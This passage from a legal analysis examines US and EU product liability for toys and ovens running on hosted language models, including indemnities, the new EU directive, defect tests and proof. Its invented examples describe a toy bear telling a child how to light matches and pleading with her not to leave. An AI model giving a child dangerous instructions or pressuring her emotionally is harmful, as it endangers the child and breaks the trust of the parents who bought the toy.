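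An indemnity clause makes the brand pay for claims against the model provider. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 required customers to indemnify it against third-party claims related to "Customer Applications", a phrase that fits a talking toy. A liability cap limits what the brand can recover from the provider. The same terms capped OpenAI's liability at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Providers often revise their terms, so a court would need the version the brand had accepted.

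Suppose the brand pays its provider $60,000 a year, and a jury awards a burned child $2 million against both companies. If the provider pays, it can ask the brand for the whole $2 million. If the brand pays and blames the model, the most it can recover under the contract is $60,000. A large toy company might negotiate better terms, but a start-up that signed up online with a credit card has probably accepted the standard ones. Some states will not enforce an indemnity for a company's own negligence unless the contract clearly covers that negligence.

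These contract terms do not bind the child, who never agreed to them. She can sue the provider for the full amount if tort law makes it liable. The provider could then use the age ban only as evidence that it did not expect its model to end up in a toy. That claim is less believable if toys on sale openly advertise the model, as PIRG found with Gemini.

### When the brand cannot pay

An indemnity is useful only if the company that gave it can pay. Character Technologies had raised $193 million by 2023 but filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. Disney offered $20 million for a non-exclusive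 licence to Character Technologies' intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

If that $20 million were all the money available and every creditor ranked equally, each would get at most 40 cents on the dollar. Injured people usually receive less, because secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are paid first. A bankruptcy filing also normally halts lawsuits against the company. The Character.AI Team (2026) said in *An Update on Character.ai* that the platform would close if no buyer was found to keep it running. If a toy brand were in that position, an injured child would go uncompensated and thousands of bears would stop talking.

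The brand's insurance may then be the only money a plaintiff can collect. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A policy with one of these exclusions could cover an injury from a toy bear's loose eye but not harm caused by anything the bear says.

If the brand is bankrupt, the family's remaining choice is to sue another company, and how much they recover depends on how the state divides responsibility. If a jury finds the model provider 30% responsible for a $2 million injury and the brand 70%, the provider would owe $600,000 in Florida, which has largely abolished joint liability, and the full $2 million in a state with full joint liability. The provider would owe nothing if the component-parts rule protects it, as the rule protected DuPont after Vitek collapsed. In Ohio, the family could still sue the toy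 shop, because state law treats a shop as the manufacturer when the actual manufacturer is insolvent.

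## Who is liable under the new EU Product Liability Directive

An injured child's rights will vary less between EU member states than between US states. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, requires every member state to make companies pay for harm from their defective products, even if the companies were careful. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Member states may not make the directive's rules stricter or weaker except where it allows them to.

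### How the model becomes part of the bear

Under the directive, a product is any movable item, and the definition expressly includes software. According to the recitals, software counts as a product whether it is stored on a device or runs in the cloud.

A component can be a physical part, software or a "related service", meaning a digital service that a product needs to perform at least one of its functions. A component is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer connects it to the product or agrees to another company doing so. The product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates.

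The bear cannot talk without the hosted model, so the model is a related service and therefore a component. The brand chose the provider and wrote the software that calls the API, which puts the component within the brand's control. If a defect in the model injures a child, the brand is as liable as if it had trained the model itself.

The oven is an even easier case, because the recitals list a voice assistant that controls products as an example of a related service. They exclude internet access from related services, so the family's broadband company is not a component maker. An oven that becomes dangerous when the connection drops could still be defective.

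Some toys let owners choose the model. A brand that offers a menu of models has consented to each of them. But under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by recommending certain suppliers. A brand that publishes instructions for connecting any model, as FoloToy does, could therefore argue that the parent's choice was outside its control. It would still be liable for defects in its own part of the design, such as the lack of a filter between an unknown model and a three-year-old.

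### When the model provider is a manufacturer

The bear's model provider is liable as a component manufacturer if its model is defective and makes the bear defective. The recitals treat anyone who develops software as a manufacturer, including the provider of an AI system, which leaves little room for the provider to object that it only answers requests and manufactures nothing. The recitals also treat software as a product because it can cause damage "through its execution", and the brand pays the provider for access to running software. The provider might still argue that a trained model is a file of numbers, since the recitals exclude "information" and "mere source code" from the definition of a product, but that argument doesn't describe what the brand buys.

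The model is also a product itself, so if a parent connects a model that the brand never approved, the family can sue its provider as the manufacturer of defective software.

A provider can also become a manufacturer of the whole bear by letting the brand put the provider's logo on it. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a coffee machine that had caught fire in Finland. A Philips subsidiary had made the machine in Romania, but it carried the Philips trademark. The court held that a company counts as the producer if it puts its name on a product or lets another company do so, even if it doesn't present itself as the producer in any other way. That ruling interpreted the old directive, but the new directive's recitals contain similar reasoning. As under safety law, a large logo on the box is riskier for the provider than small print naming its model.

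### From the factory to the marketplace

The liability rules define a manufacturer more broadly than EU safety law does, and so also cover the factory.

| Company | When it is liable for a defective bear |
|---|---|
| Factory and device brand | In every case |
| Maker of a component | If the component is defective and made the bear defective |
| Importer | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
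| Fulfilment service provider | If the manufacturer is outside the EU and no importer or representative is inside it |
| Distributor, such as a toy shop | If no liable company in the EU can be identified, and the shop does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the family's request |
| Online marketplace | On the same terms as a shop, but only if an average consumer would think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was the seller |

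Suppose a factory in Shenzhen makes a talking bear for a brand in Ohio, and a child in Germany is burned. If a German company imported the bear, the family can sue that company in Germany, and the company can then try to recover the money from the brand or the factory. If the brand appointed an authorised representative in the EU, the family can sue the representative too, though a representative that agreed to keep the brand's documents may not have expected to be liable for what the bear says.

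If there is no importer or representative, a fulfilment service provider may be liable. A company that stores the bears in Poland and posts them to customers qualifies because it performs at least two of the four listed services (warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching) without owning the goods. Ordinary postal and parcel companies are exempt. A marketplace that runs such a warehouse is liable on the same basis, so a European court would not need to decide what counts as a distributor, which the CPSC and Amazon disputed.

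The family's position is weakest if a seller in Shenzhen posts the bear straight to their home. The marketplace that listed it may then be the only company they can reach, and it is liable only if it looked like the seller. EU safety law should prevent this, because it requires a company in the EU to take responsibility for every toy. But a seller that ignores that rule may also have ignored the others, so the families most likely to need a European company to sue are especially likely to lack one. Member states may set up compensation funds for people who cannot recover from anyone, but the directive does not require them to.

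### A provider that bans children and sells to a toymaker

A component maker is not liable if it proves that the finished product's defect came from that product's design or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave it. This defence could matter if a toymaker's bear tells a child how to light a match, and the model provider accepted the toymaker as a customer even though its terms forbid any use by under-18s, as Google's Gemini terms do.

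The provider would first deny that its model was defective, as it would in a US court. If the court disagreed, the provider would blame the bear's design, because the brand put a model meant for adults into a toy for three-year-olds, wrote the instructions and decided how much to filter. If the model's only fault is that it was too adult for a young child's toy, this defence should succeed.

The ban helps the provider less than it might expect. Under the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a provider can easily foresee use in a toy if the customer's account is in a toy company's name. This strengthens the argument that the model was defective, but it does not change who designed the bear, and the defence has no exception for a component maker that knew about a bad design. A family suing the provider for knowingly supplying a toymaker would have a better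 claim under national negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

The provider is much more likely to be liable if its own component fails. If it sold the brand a filter for children's products and the filter let a harmful answer through, the brand's design is not to blame. The same applies if the provider changes a model without renaming it and a toy bear that used to refuse questions about matches starts answering them. The provider might argue that the brand made a poor design decision by relying on a model that could change, and a court could accept this if the provider had offered a fixed version.

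The rule about instructions also protects a provider that builds a custom model to the brand's faulty specification. In the United States, similar involvement could make the provider liable.

### Responsibility after the sale

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they placed the product on the market. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, a related service or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If a brand switches its toy bears to a cheaper model in 2028, and the new model's output includes instructions for lighting matches, the brand is liable for harm from bears it sold two years earlier.

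The brand is also responsible for the provider's updates to the service, because it agreed to them by building the bear around that service. The recitals give the similar example of an appliance maker that lets another company update its appliances.

The directive does not oblige a company to provide updates, but if the bear becomes unsafe without an update that the brand could have supplied, the brand is liable for the injuries. A company can reduce its liability if the owner negligently failed to install an update. This will seldom help the bear's brand, because it makes most of its changes on its own server.

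Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available, counts as its manufacturer. According to the recitals, a product modified by software counts as made available when the change takes effect. A company that buys a bankrupt brand's server and changes the model would therefore probably be liable if the change was substantial, even though it may fall outside toy safety law.

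A brand can still avoid liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was within its control did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the company itself knew. A brand may be unable to predict a language model's reply in a particular case, but after two years of published tests it could hardly argue that nobody knew toys running on these models gave dangerous answers.

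An injured person has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

### Sharing the bill

If several companies are liable for the same injury, the family can collect the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the others under national law. A model provider that is liable alongside a bankrupt brand owes the whole sum, as it would in a US state with full joint liability.

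No contract can limit or exclude a company's liability to the injured person, so a clause in the bear's app that caps damages at the purchase price does not affect her claim. Member states cannot cap liability either. Germany's previous law capped the total for injuries from the same defect in identical products at €85 million, which could have limited compensation if thousands of bears shared one faulty model.

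The directive is less clear about contracts between companies. The liability caps in large providers' API terms are probably still valid, because the directive leaves reimbursement to national law and prohibits exclusions only "in relation to the injured person". But a court could decide otherwise. The directive expressly lets a brand agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software maker, and one could infer that large providers are not allowed such agreements, which would threaten their caps and indemnities.

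A toy brand is likely to blame the parents for leaving matches within reach. A court may reduce a company's liability if the injured person, or someone for whom she is responsible, was at fault. A child is not responsible for her parents, so their carelessness should count as the act of a third party, which does not reduce her compensation. The company might still ask the parents for a contribution if national law allows it. The child's own carelessness will rarely matter either. German law does not hold children under seven, who make up most of the bear's users, responsible for harm they cause, and courts apply the same limit when deciding whether a child contributed to her own injury.

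### Which injuries count

Compensation covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work. If an oven burns down a kitchen, its owner can claim for the kitchen but not for the oven, even if the fault lay entirely in the hosted model. The owner would have to claim for the oven under the seller's guarantee. The new directive removes the old one's €500 threshold for property damage.

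Personal injury now expressly includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to the recitals, the damage must be medically certified, affect the victim's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. A child who sleeps badly for a week after the bear begs her not to leave could not claim compensation. If a doctor diagnosed an anxiety disorder, she could claim for the cost of therapy, and for her distress if national law allows it. Unlike claimants in many US states, she would not also need a physical injury, which is a large advantage.

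The directive does not cover privacy violations or purely financial losses. A family whose toy secretly photographed them would need to rely on data protection law instead.

### Getting the transcript

The family must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but most of the evidence is on servers they cannot see. Once they present enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose its relevant evidence. For the bear, this could include the transcript, the written instructions, the filter settings and a record of which model was running. A court can also require a company to compile new documents, such as a count of similar replies. Courts must keep disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets, but secrecy alone is not a reason to refuse disclosure.

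These rules apply only to the parties to the case. If the family sues the brand alone, the directive gives them no right to the model provider's records, which is a good reason to sue both. The directive also offers no way to recover a transcript that the brand deleted after 90 days. Whether a court punishes a company for deleting evidence depends on national law.

Several presumptions then help the family. A court must presume a defect if the defendant does not disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. An oven that heats up when nobody has spoken to it malfunctions just as obviously. The bear's answer about matches is harder to call a malfunction, because the bear is designed to talk and was doing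 so.

If a product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. For example, a burn is a typical result of a toy teaching a small child to light matches. But under the directive's recitals, courts should rely mainly on similar cases to decide what is typical, and there are none yet for toys that run on language models.

The widest presumption applies to technically or scientifically complex cases. If the family still faces excessive difficulty proving its case after disclosure, it only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The recitals list machine learning as one source of complexity, and the family does not have to explain how the model works. The defendant can still rebut any presumption.

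Without a transcript, a claimant may not meet even this lower standard. In the earlier invented example of 50,000 bears, about 208 children a year get a dangerous answer about matches, and about two are burned as a result. Suppose that ten other owners would burn themselves with matches anyway. If a court knows only that a burned child owned the bear, the chance that the bear caused the burn is about 2 in 12, or 17%, which is too low to be called likely. If a transcript shows that the child was one of the 208, the chance rises to 98%, because only about 0.04 of those 208 children would have been burned anyway. Children who ask about matches are probably more drawn to fire than others, but even if their ordinary risk were ten times higher, the chance would still be 83%.

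### Wrong advice about horseradish

The bear's brand will probably argue that it sold a toy and that the injury came from information. Its best authority is a case about an Austrian newspaper, the *Kronen-Zeitung*, which on 31 December 2016 printed a herbal medicine column recommending grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. One reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction.

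In *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The court treated the advice as a service and the paper as merely its medium. Because the advice concerned neither the presentation nor the use of the newspaper, it was not one of the newspaper's characteristics. The reader could still bring other claims, such as one based on the publisher's fault.

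The brand can fairly compare the matches to the horseradish, since both are separate items and the bear only passed on words about the matches. The new recitals support this argument. They state that information is not a product and that the directive does not apply to the content of media files or e-books.

The comparison with a newspaper is weaker than it looks, because a newspaper is the same object whatever its columnist writes, while the bear is made to produce speech and the software that composes its replies is part of the product. The court also relied on the old directive not covering services, but the new one covers related services. Its recitals give the example of supplying traffic data to a navigation system. Since traffic data is purely information, a product can evidently be defective because a service feeds it wrong information. The recitals also state that a manufacturer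 that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

A court should therefore treat the answer about matches as evidence of a defect in the bear, though the recital on information leaves some doubt. As in the United States, the family would have a stronger case if it criticised the guardrails rather than the answer itself. A bear that begs a child to stay hardly raises this problem, because the harm comes from its behaviour rather than from advice.

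The *KRONE* ruling does not cover the oven's false statement that it is off, because that statement concerns the use of the oven. The advice about pink chicken is less clear, because chicken is a separate item. But someone who asks an oven whether dinner is cooked is using the oven, and the answer determines when she turns it off.

### Late countries and bears already sold

A directive normally binds companies only through national legislation. In August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing the new directive. Twelve member states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had taken no publicly known steps. Germany finished in October, when its parliament passed a law that takes effect on 9 December. The law is the first complete overhaul of German product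 liability law since 1989, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Northern Ireland must also implement the directive by 9 December, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*.

If a member state is late in putting the directive into national law, a child there cannot sue a toy brand directly under the directive. The court has to apply the existing national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. The family might also be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

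National versions of the directive will differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland will keep excluding the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany retains it for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the presumption for complex cases easier to use, and Denmark wants to keep its fault-based rules for distributors. The directive does not clearly permit the last two variations, so courts may have to decide whether they are valid.

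Toy bears placed on the market before 9 December 2026 remain under the old directive. The new directive originally covered only products placed on the market after that date, so neither directive covered those placed on the market on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

The 1985 directive, as quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *VI v KRONE* (2021), defines a product as a movable item or electricity and does not mention software. The bear is a movable item, so its brand can still be liable under the old directive. But the family can't use the new rules on evidence, and a company is not liable if the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. If the brand switches to a worse model in January, it could use that defence for a bear that reached a shop in November, but not for one that arrived at Christmas, which the new directive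 covers.

A substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new directive, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). As under EU safety law, a modification is substantial only if the original risk assessment did not foresee it. Changing the model in an older bear might therefore bring the bear under the new directive, but not if the brand had planned for the change in that assessment. The family may also have a claim under the new directive against the model's provider, because a model released in January 2027 is arguably a new software product, however old the bear is.

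### The law that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order AI providers to produce evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

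A child burned after talking to an AI toy bear loses fairly little from the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive, because she can claim under the Product Liability Directive without proving fault and with help on evidence similar to what the proposal offered. The withdrawal matters more for losses the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover, such as discrimination, and for claims against organisations that only use AI. For example, if a nursery school left children alone with the bear for hours, a family would have to prove the school's negligence under ordinary national law, because the school is not the bear's manufacturer.

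Some members of the European Parliament want the proposal back. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by its withdrawal, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that supply, adapt and use a model. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules in a parliamentary debate in October 2026, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay for the damage. Neither side's argument fits the bear very well. The AI Act does not compensate anyone for a burn, and from 9 December the no-fault rule that covers the charger will also cover the bear's language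 model.

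## Whether the law of defects fits behaviour that varies by chance

In both the United States and the EU, an injured child's claim against the maker of a toy usually depends on whether the toy was defective. Suppose a five-year-old asks a talking toy bear how Daddy lights the candles. The bear tells her where people keep matches and how to strike one, and she burns her hand. When her mother asks the same question that evening, the bear says to ask a grown-up. Nobody changed the bear between the two answers. Courts developed the law of defects mainly for products that are dangerous every time or have something broken inside them, and the bear doesn't fit either description.

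### Whether the reply is a manufacturing defect

A manufacturing defect occurs when one unit departs from its intended design, such as a bear with a badly sewn eye. A design defect affects every unit, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains. The distinction matters in US law because a company is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was, whereas a family that challenges the design usually has to show that the company should have chosen a better one.

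The brand would argue that the reply did not depart from the product's design, because the engineers intended the software to choose its words at random. On this view, a bad reply does not show that the product is broken.

The family could answer that the reply did depart from the intended design, because the brand had instructed the model in writing never to explain how to use fire. They might compare the bear to an exploding drink bottle. A bottler knows that a tiny fraction of its bottles will have hairline cracks, and it is still liable for each cracked bottle that injures somebody.

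But a cracked bottle differs from the others in the crate before it explodes, and an expert can point to the crack. The bear that gave the bad answer is identical to the other bears, which all had the same small chance of giving it. The family would have to call the reply itself the defective unit, and would then face again the argument that ideas are not products.

The family's argument could also make liability too broad. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2026) compares AI safety measures with an airbag. The airbag's maker intends it to inflate when certain physical triggers occur, so an airbag that follows that rule has not malfunctioned, even if the passenger is hurt. Developers usually state an AI safety measure as a goal, such as "filter harmful content". Every harmful reply then departs from what the developer intended, so the developer is strictly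 liable for it under the Third Restatement's definition, however good the filter is. Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, calls this a "perfection tax" because it penalises companies for adding safety measures.

A court could avoid that result by treating the instruction as a goal and the working software as the design. This seems the more natural reading, since no competent engineer believes that writing "never explain fire" guarantees that the model never will. Manufacturing defects would then be rare but possible. For example, if the server lost the written instructions during one request and the model answered without them, that conversation would depart from the design in the ordinary sense.

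### What parents expect of a bear

The family has a better chance if it argues that the design is defective. US courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, as Drug and Device Law Blog's *AI Enters the Exam Room* (2026) summarises it, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The family can make this argument without statistics, because parents expect a small child's toy not to teach the child to light matches, even if they don't know how a language model works.

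The test is harder to apply when failures are very rare. No toy running on a language model can meet a parent's expectation that it will never give a dangerous answer. A parent who knew that the failure rate was one in a million might accept it, as parents accept that children sometimes fall off swings. Geistfeld prefers this test because consumers who have received an adequate warning do not expect a product to be free of all risk, so a harmful reply would not automatically count as a malfunction.

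Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, describes critics' objection that the test does little for safety when a danger is obvious, because consumers then expect it. After two years of news stories about AI toys and knives, a brand could argue that parents already know the risk. A court should be reluctant to accept this argument from a company that labels its toy "safe for ages 3 and up", because the company would be relying on its industry's bad reputation to contradict its own label.

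Most US courts no longer judge defects by consumer expectations alone. According to Geistfeld's casebook *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, they use the other main test, which compares a product's risks with its benefits, to help decide what consumers may expect.

### The price of a filter

Under the risk-utility test, the family has to show that the brand could have used a reasonable alternative design that was safer, affordable and practical. *Operational Agency* (2026) gives content filters as an example. It also argues that it is unreasonable to choose "brittle" safeguards, which users can easily get around, when sturdier ones are feasible.

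This approach suits the bear because its design features stay fixed while its replies vary. A court can examine the filter, the temperature setting or the length of the memory without deciding why the bear said a particular word. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) reports that courts in most chatbot cases have examined individual features this way, although at least one treated an entire chatbot as a product.

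The comparison of cost and risk resembles the formula for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under that formula, a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm.

Suppose families own 50,000 bears and each bear handles 40 exchanges a day, twice as many as in the earlier testing example. That makes 2 million exchanges a day. If one reply in a million is harmful, the bears give an average of two harmful replies a day, or 730 a year, and each bear has about a 1.5% chance of giving at least one during the year. A filter that costs $25,000 a year and stops 90% of harmful replies would prevent 657 a year. The filter pays for itself if a harmful reply costs more than about $38 on average.

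Most harmful replies cause no injury, because the child ignores them. In the earlier invented example, one in 100 dangerous answers about matches led to a burn. If that ratio holds for all harmful replies, the filter is worth buying as long as the average burn costs more than about $3,800, counting pain as well as medical bills. The filter costs 50 cents per bear per year, so a company that left it out of a $99 toy would have difficulty defending that choice to a jury.

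The break-even figure depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows by changing one at a time.

| Assumption | Harmful replies prevented in a year | Break-even cost of a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 657 | $38 |
| One reply in 100,000 is harmful | 6,570 | $3.80 |
| Each bear handles 5 exchanges a day | 82 | $304 |
| The filter stops only half of harmful replies | 365 | $68 |
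| The filter also blocks one harmless reply in 1,000, at a cost of one cent each | 657 | $49 |
| The brand has sold only 500 bears | 6.6 | $3,805 |

In the last row, the filter costs the small brand $50 per bear per year. Oddly, a court might therefore find the small brand's bear acceptable without the filter but a large brand's identical bear defective. This problem is smaller if the filter's supplier charges by use.

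The example's assumption that every exchange is equally risky is less realistic, because PIRG found that guardrails weaken in long conversations. If all 730 harmful replies went to the 500 most talkative children, each of them would have a 77% chance of hearing at least one during the year. The other 49,500 would hear none, so the 1.5% figure would not match any child's actual risk.

Failures are also not independent, because all the bears use the same server. If a faulty update raised the rate to one in 1,000 for a day, the bears would give 2,000 harmful replies that day, about as many as they would normally give in nearly three years. A filter might also perform worse in homes than in tests, because children phrase questions in ways that testers did not think of.

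An average calculated from a brand's own records can also miss rare disasters. If one harmful reply in 100,000 led to a death, and a court valued that death at $10 million, deaths alone would add $100 to the average cost of a harmful reply, which is enough to justify the filter. But at 730 harmful replies a year, the brand would expect one death about every 137 years, so its records would probably never show the risk.

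A more radical alternative is to avoid generating replies at random. *When the Tool Breaks* (Austin Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) proposes that, in AI for legal research, a company's choice of a system that generates text by chance should count as a design defect if the use is high-stakes and a feasible alternative would never invent sources. For the bear, the alternative would be a fixed script like Hello Barbie's. The brand could reply that a scripted doll is a different and duller product, not a safer version of the same one. That reply is fairly strong for stories and jokes but weak for questions about matches, which a recorded sentence can answer just as well. It is weaker still for the oven, because a language model can interpret the owner's request without unrestricted control of the heat.

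### Warning parents about a rate

A product can also be defective because its maker did not warn of a foreseeable risk. A notice that the bear "may occasionally say unexpected things" gives a parent almost no useful information. A notice that the bear gave dangerous advice in three out of 1,000 hour-long test conversations would let the parent decide whether to buy it and whether to stay in the room while a child plays with it.

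Austin Litle and colleagues argue that a vendor who knows its product's documented error rate and markets it as reliable has not given an adequate warning. This reasoning applies well to a brand that has measured its product's failures and withheld the results. It also gives a less scrupulous brand a reason not to measure them, though a company can be liable for risks that reasonable testing would have revealed.

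Even an honest warning protects only children whose parents act on it, for example by limiting the length of conversations. US courts also generally expect a company to remove a danger through better design if it reasonably can, rather than just warn about it. So a warning label should not free the company from liability if it could have bought a filter for 50 cents per bear.

### The safety people are entitled to expect

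The EU's Product Liability Directive applies a single test of defectiveness to all these situations, so a court does not have to classify the bear's reply as a manufacturing or design failure. According to the recitals in the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the directive's final text before publication, the court should consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what a particular buyer expected.

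Several of the factors listed in the directive favour the child. The court must consider the specific needs of the intended users, who here are too young to recognise bad advice. It must also consider the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. The bear keeps a running summary of what the child has told it and acquires new abilities when the brand switches models, although the brand could point out that the model itself does not learn from their conversations.

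*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggested that the draft directive could be read as placing a chatbot's unpredictable reasoning beyond its manufacturer's control. That reading is hard to defend under the final recitals, which keep manufacturers liable for harmful unexpected behaviour. The recitals also refer to a legitimate expectation that companies design software to prevent hazardous behaviour.

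A court should also take account of recalls and other safety interventions, including those by companies that the directive makes potentially liable. A model provider's decision to suspend a toy brand could be evidence of a defect if the provider is one of those companies, but it would not create a presumption of one. If a company sells a filter whose purpose is to prevent harm, any failure to prevent it is another factor, which brings EU law closer to the perfection tax. The later release of a safer model does not by itself prove that the bear was defective.

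These factors don't settle whether people are entitled to expect a rate of zero. The closest precedents concern blood. In *Scholten v Sanquin* (1999), an Amsterdam court held that blood that had infected a patient with HIV was defective, because the public was entitled to expect blood free of HIV and did not generally know about the remaining risk. The supplier estimated that risk at one in a million, the same rate as in the bear example. An English judge reached a similar conclusion about blood infected with hepatitis C in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), although later English judges have criticised his reasoning.

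The brand would prefer to rely on a 1980 statement by the European Commission, which *Is There a Defect in the European Court's Defect Test?* (Bergkamp, 2015) quotes in a note. The Commission agreed that nobody can expect protection from risks that are inherent in a product and generally known, such as the damage alcohol does to health. Language models' mistakes are arguably both inherent and generally known. However, parents who know that chatbots make factual errors may not know that a toy could explain how to use matches, and the risk is not inherent in toy bears, because they worked well for a century without talking. The blood cases are still an imperfect guide because infected blood is very likely to harm the patient, while in the invented example only one dangerous reply in 100 causes a burn.

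### Boston Scientific and the shared risk

In *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik v AOK Sachsen-Anhalt* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a medical device can be defective because of a risk it shares with similar devices, even if nobody has found a fault in that device.

According to West's *Defective Products* (2015), the batteries of some pacemakers could run down early without warning, and a switch in some implanted defibrillators could stick. Michelmores' *What constitutes defective product* puts the risk of failure at 17 to 20 times the normal level. Patients had operations to replace their devices, and German health insurers asked the manufacturer to pay. The insurers could not show that any of the replaced devices would have failed.

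In a passage that Sanchez-Graells quotes in *Don't skip a beat*, the court allowed every pacemaker or defibrillator in a series to be classified as defective once the series had a potential defect. It relied on the devices' function, the vulnerability of the patients and the "abnormal potential for damage". The manufacturer also had to pay for operations that were necessary to overcome the defect. This clearly covered the pacemaker operations, but the German court had to decide whether switching off the defibrillators' magnetic function would have been enough.

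Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. West reads it as covering only products with unusual functions, vulnerable users and an abnormally high potential for damage. Michelmores also doubts that it applies outside healthcare, but notes that some commentators expect it to cover other products that could do exceptional damage. In Principle's *New criterion for evaluating product safety* reads it more broadly. Bergkamp criticises the court for painting "with a broad brush" and avoiding difficult questions about acceptable risk.

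The new directive's recitals support a modest extension. They give life-sustaining medical devices as an example of products that raise especially high safety expectations, which implies that other products can too. But under the recitals, a court may find a product defective without proof that the individual unit is defective only if another from the same production series has already been proven defective.

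The bear's users are vulnerable, but nobody's life depends on the toy, so a court would have to stretch the ruling to cover it. An oven that might turn itself on is a somewhat better candidate because it could burn down a house. In either case, the ruling would add less than it did for pacemakers. The insurers needed it because some pacemakers in the series were faulty and others were probably fine. All the bears share one server and one set of instructions, so proof that one bear's design is defective also proves that the others are.

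The ruling also does not solve the family's hardest problem, which is causation. A court that accepts that every bear is defective must still decide whether the bear's advice led to this child's burn. The ruling would not help parents who throw the bear away as a precaution either, because although surgery to remove a pacemaker is a personal injury, the directive does not cover the price of the bear or the burned oven.

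### Proving a reply that nobody can repeat

After an accident with an ordinary appliance, an expert can test the appliance to see whether the fault recurs. With the bear, the value of such a test depends on how common the failure is. If the bear gives the dangerous answer one time in 24, asking the question 100 times has about a 99% chance of producing it at least once. If it gives that answer one time in a million, asking 1,000 times has only a 0.1% chance. The brand cannot fairly present those 1,000 safe answers as proof that the child is mistaken, because they rule out only failure rates above about three in 1,000.

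The expert also needs the same model, instructions, filter settings and conversation history. Once a provider retires the model, the brand cannot recreate the test unless the provider has kept a working copy and agrees to run it. Careful brands will therefore save the settings and test results for each version, even though a family's lawyer could use those records to show that the brand knew its failure rate.

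Missing transcripts have different consequences in the EU and the US. Under the directive's recitals, a court should presume that a product is defective if it lacks a legally required means of recording its operation. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, so this presumption could apply to the bear from August 2028 if its AI is high-risk. In US federal courts, a judge can tell the jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to keep them from the other side. A brand that routinely deletes transcripts after 90 days, before it hears of an injury, will usually avoid that instruction.

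US law also has a malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer a defect from the accident itself if such accidents ordinarily result from defects and other causes are unlikely. The doctrine works for an oven that heats up in an empty kitchen. But if a child is burned by a match after talking to a toy, the burn alone does not show that the toy was defective, because children also burn themselves with matches when no toy is involved. The family needs a transcript, a recording or a believable witness to show what the toy said, and the witness may be a young child.

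### Defences based on unpredictability

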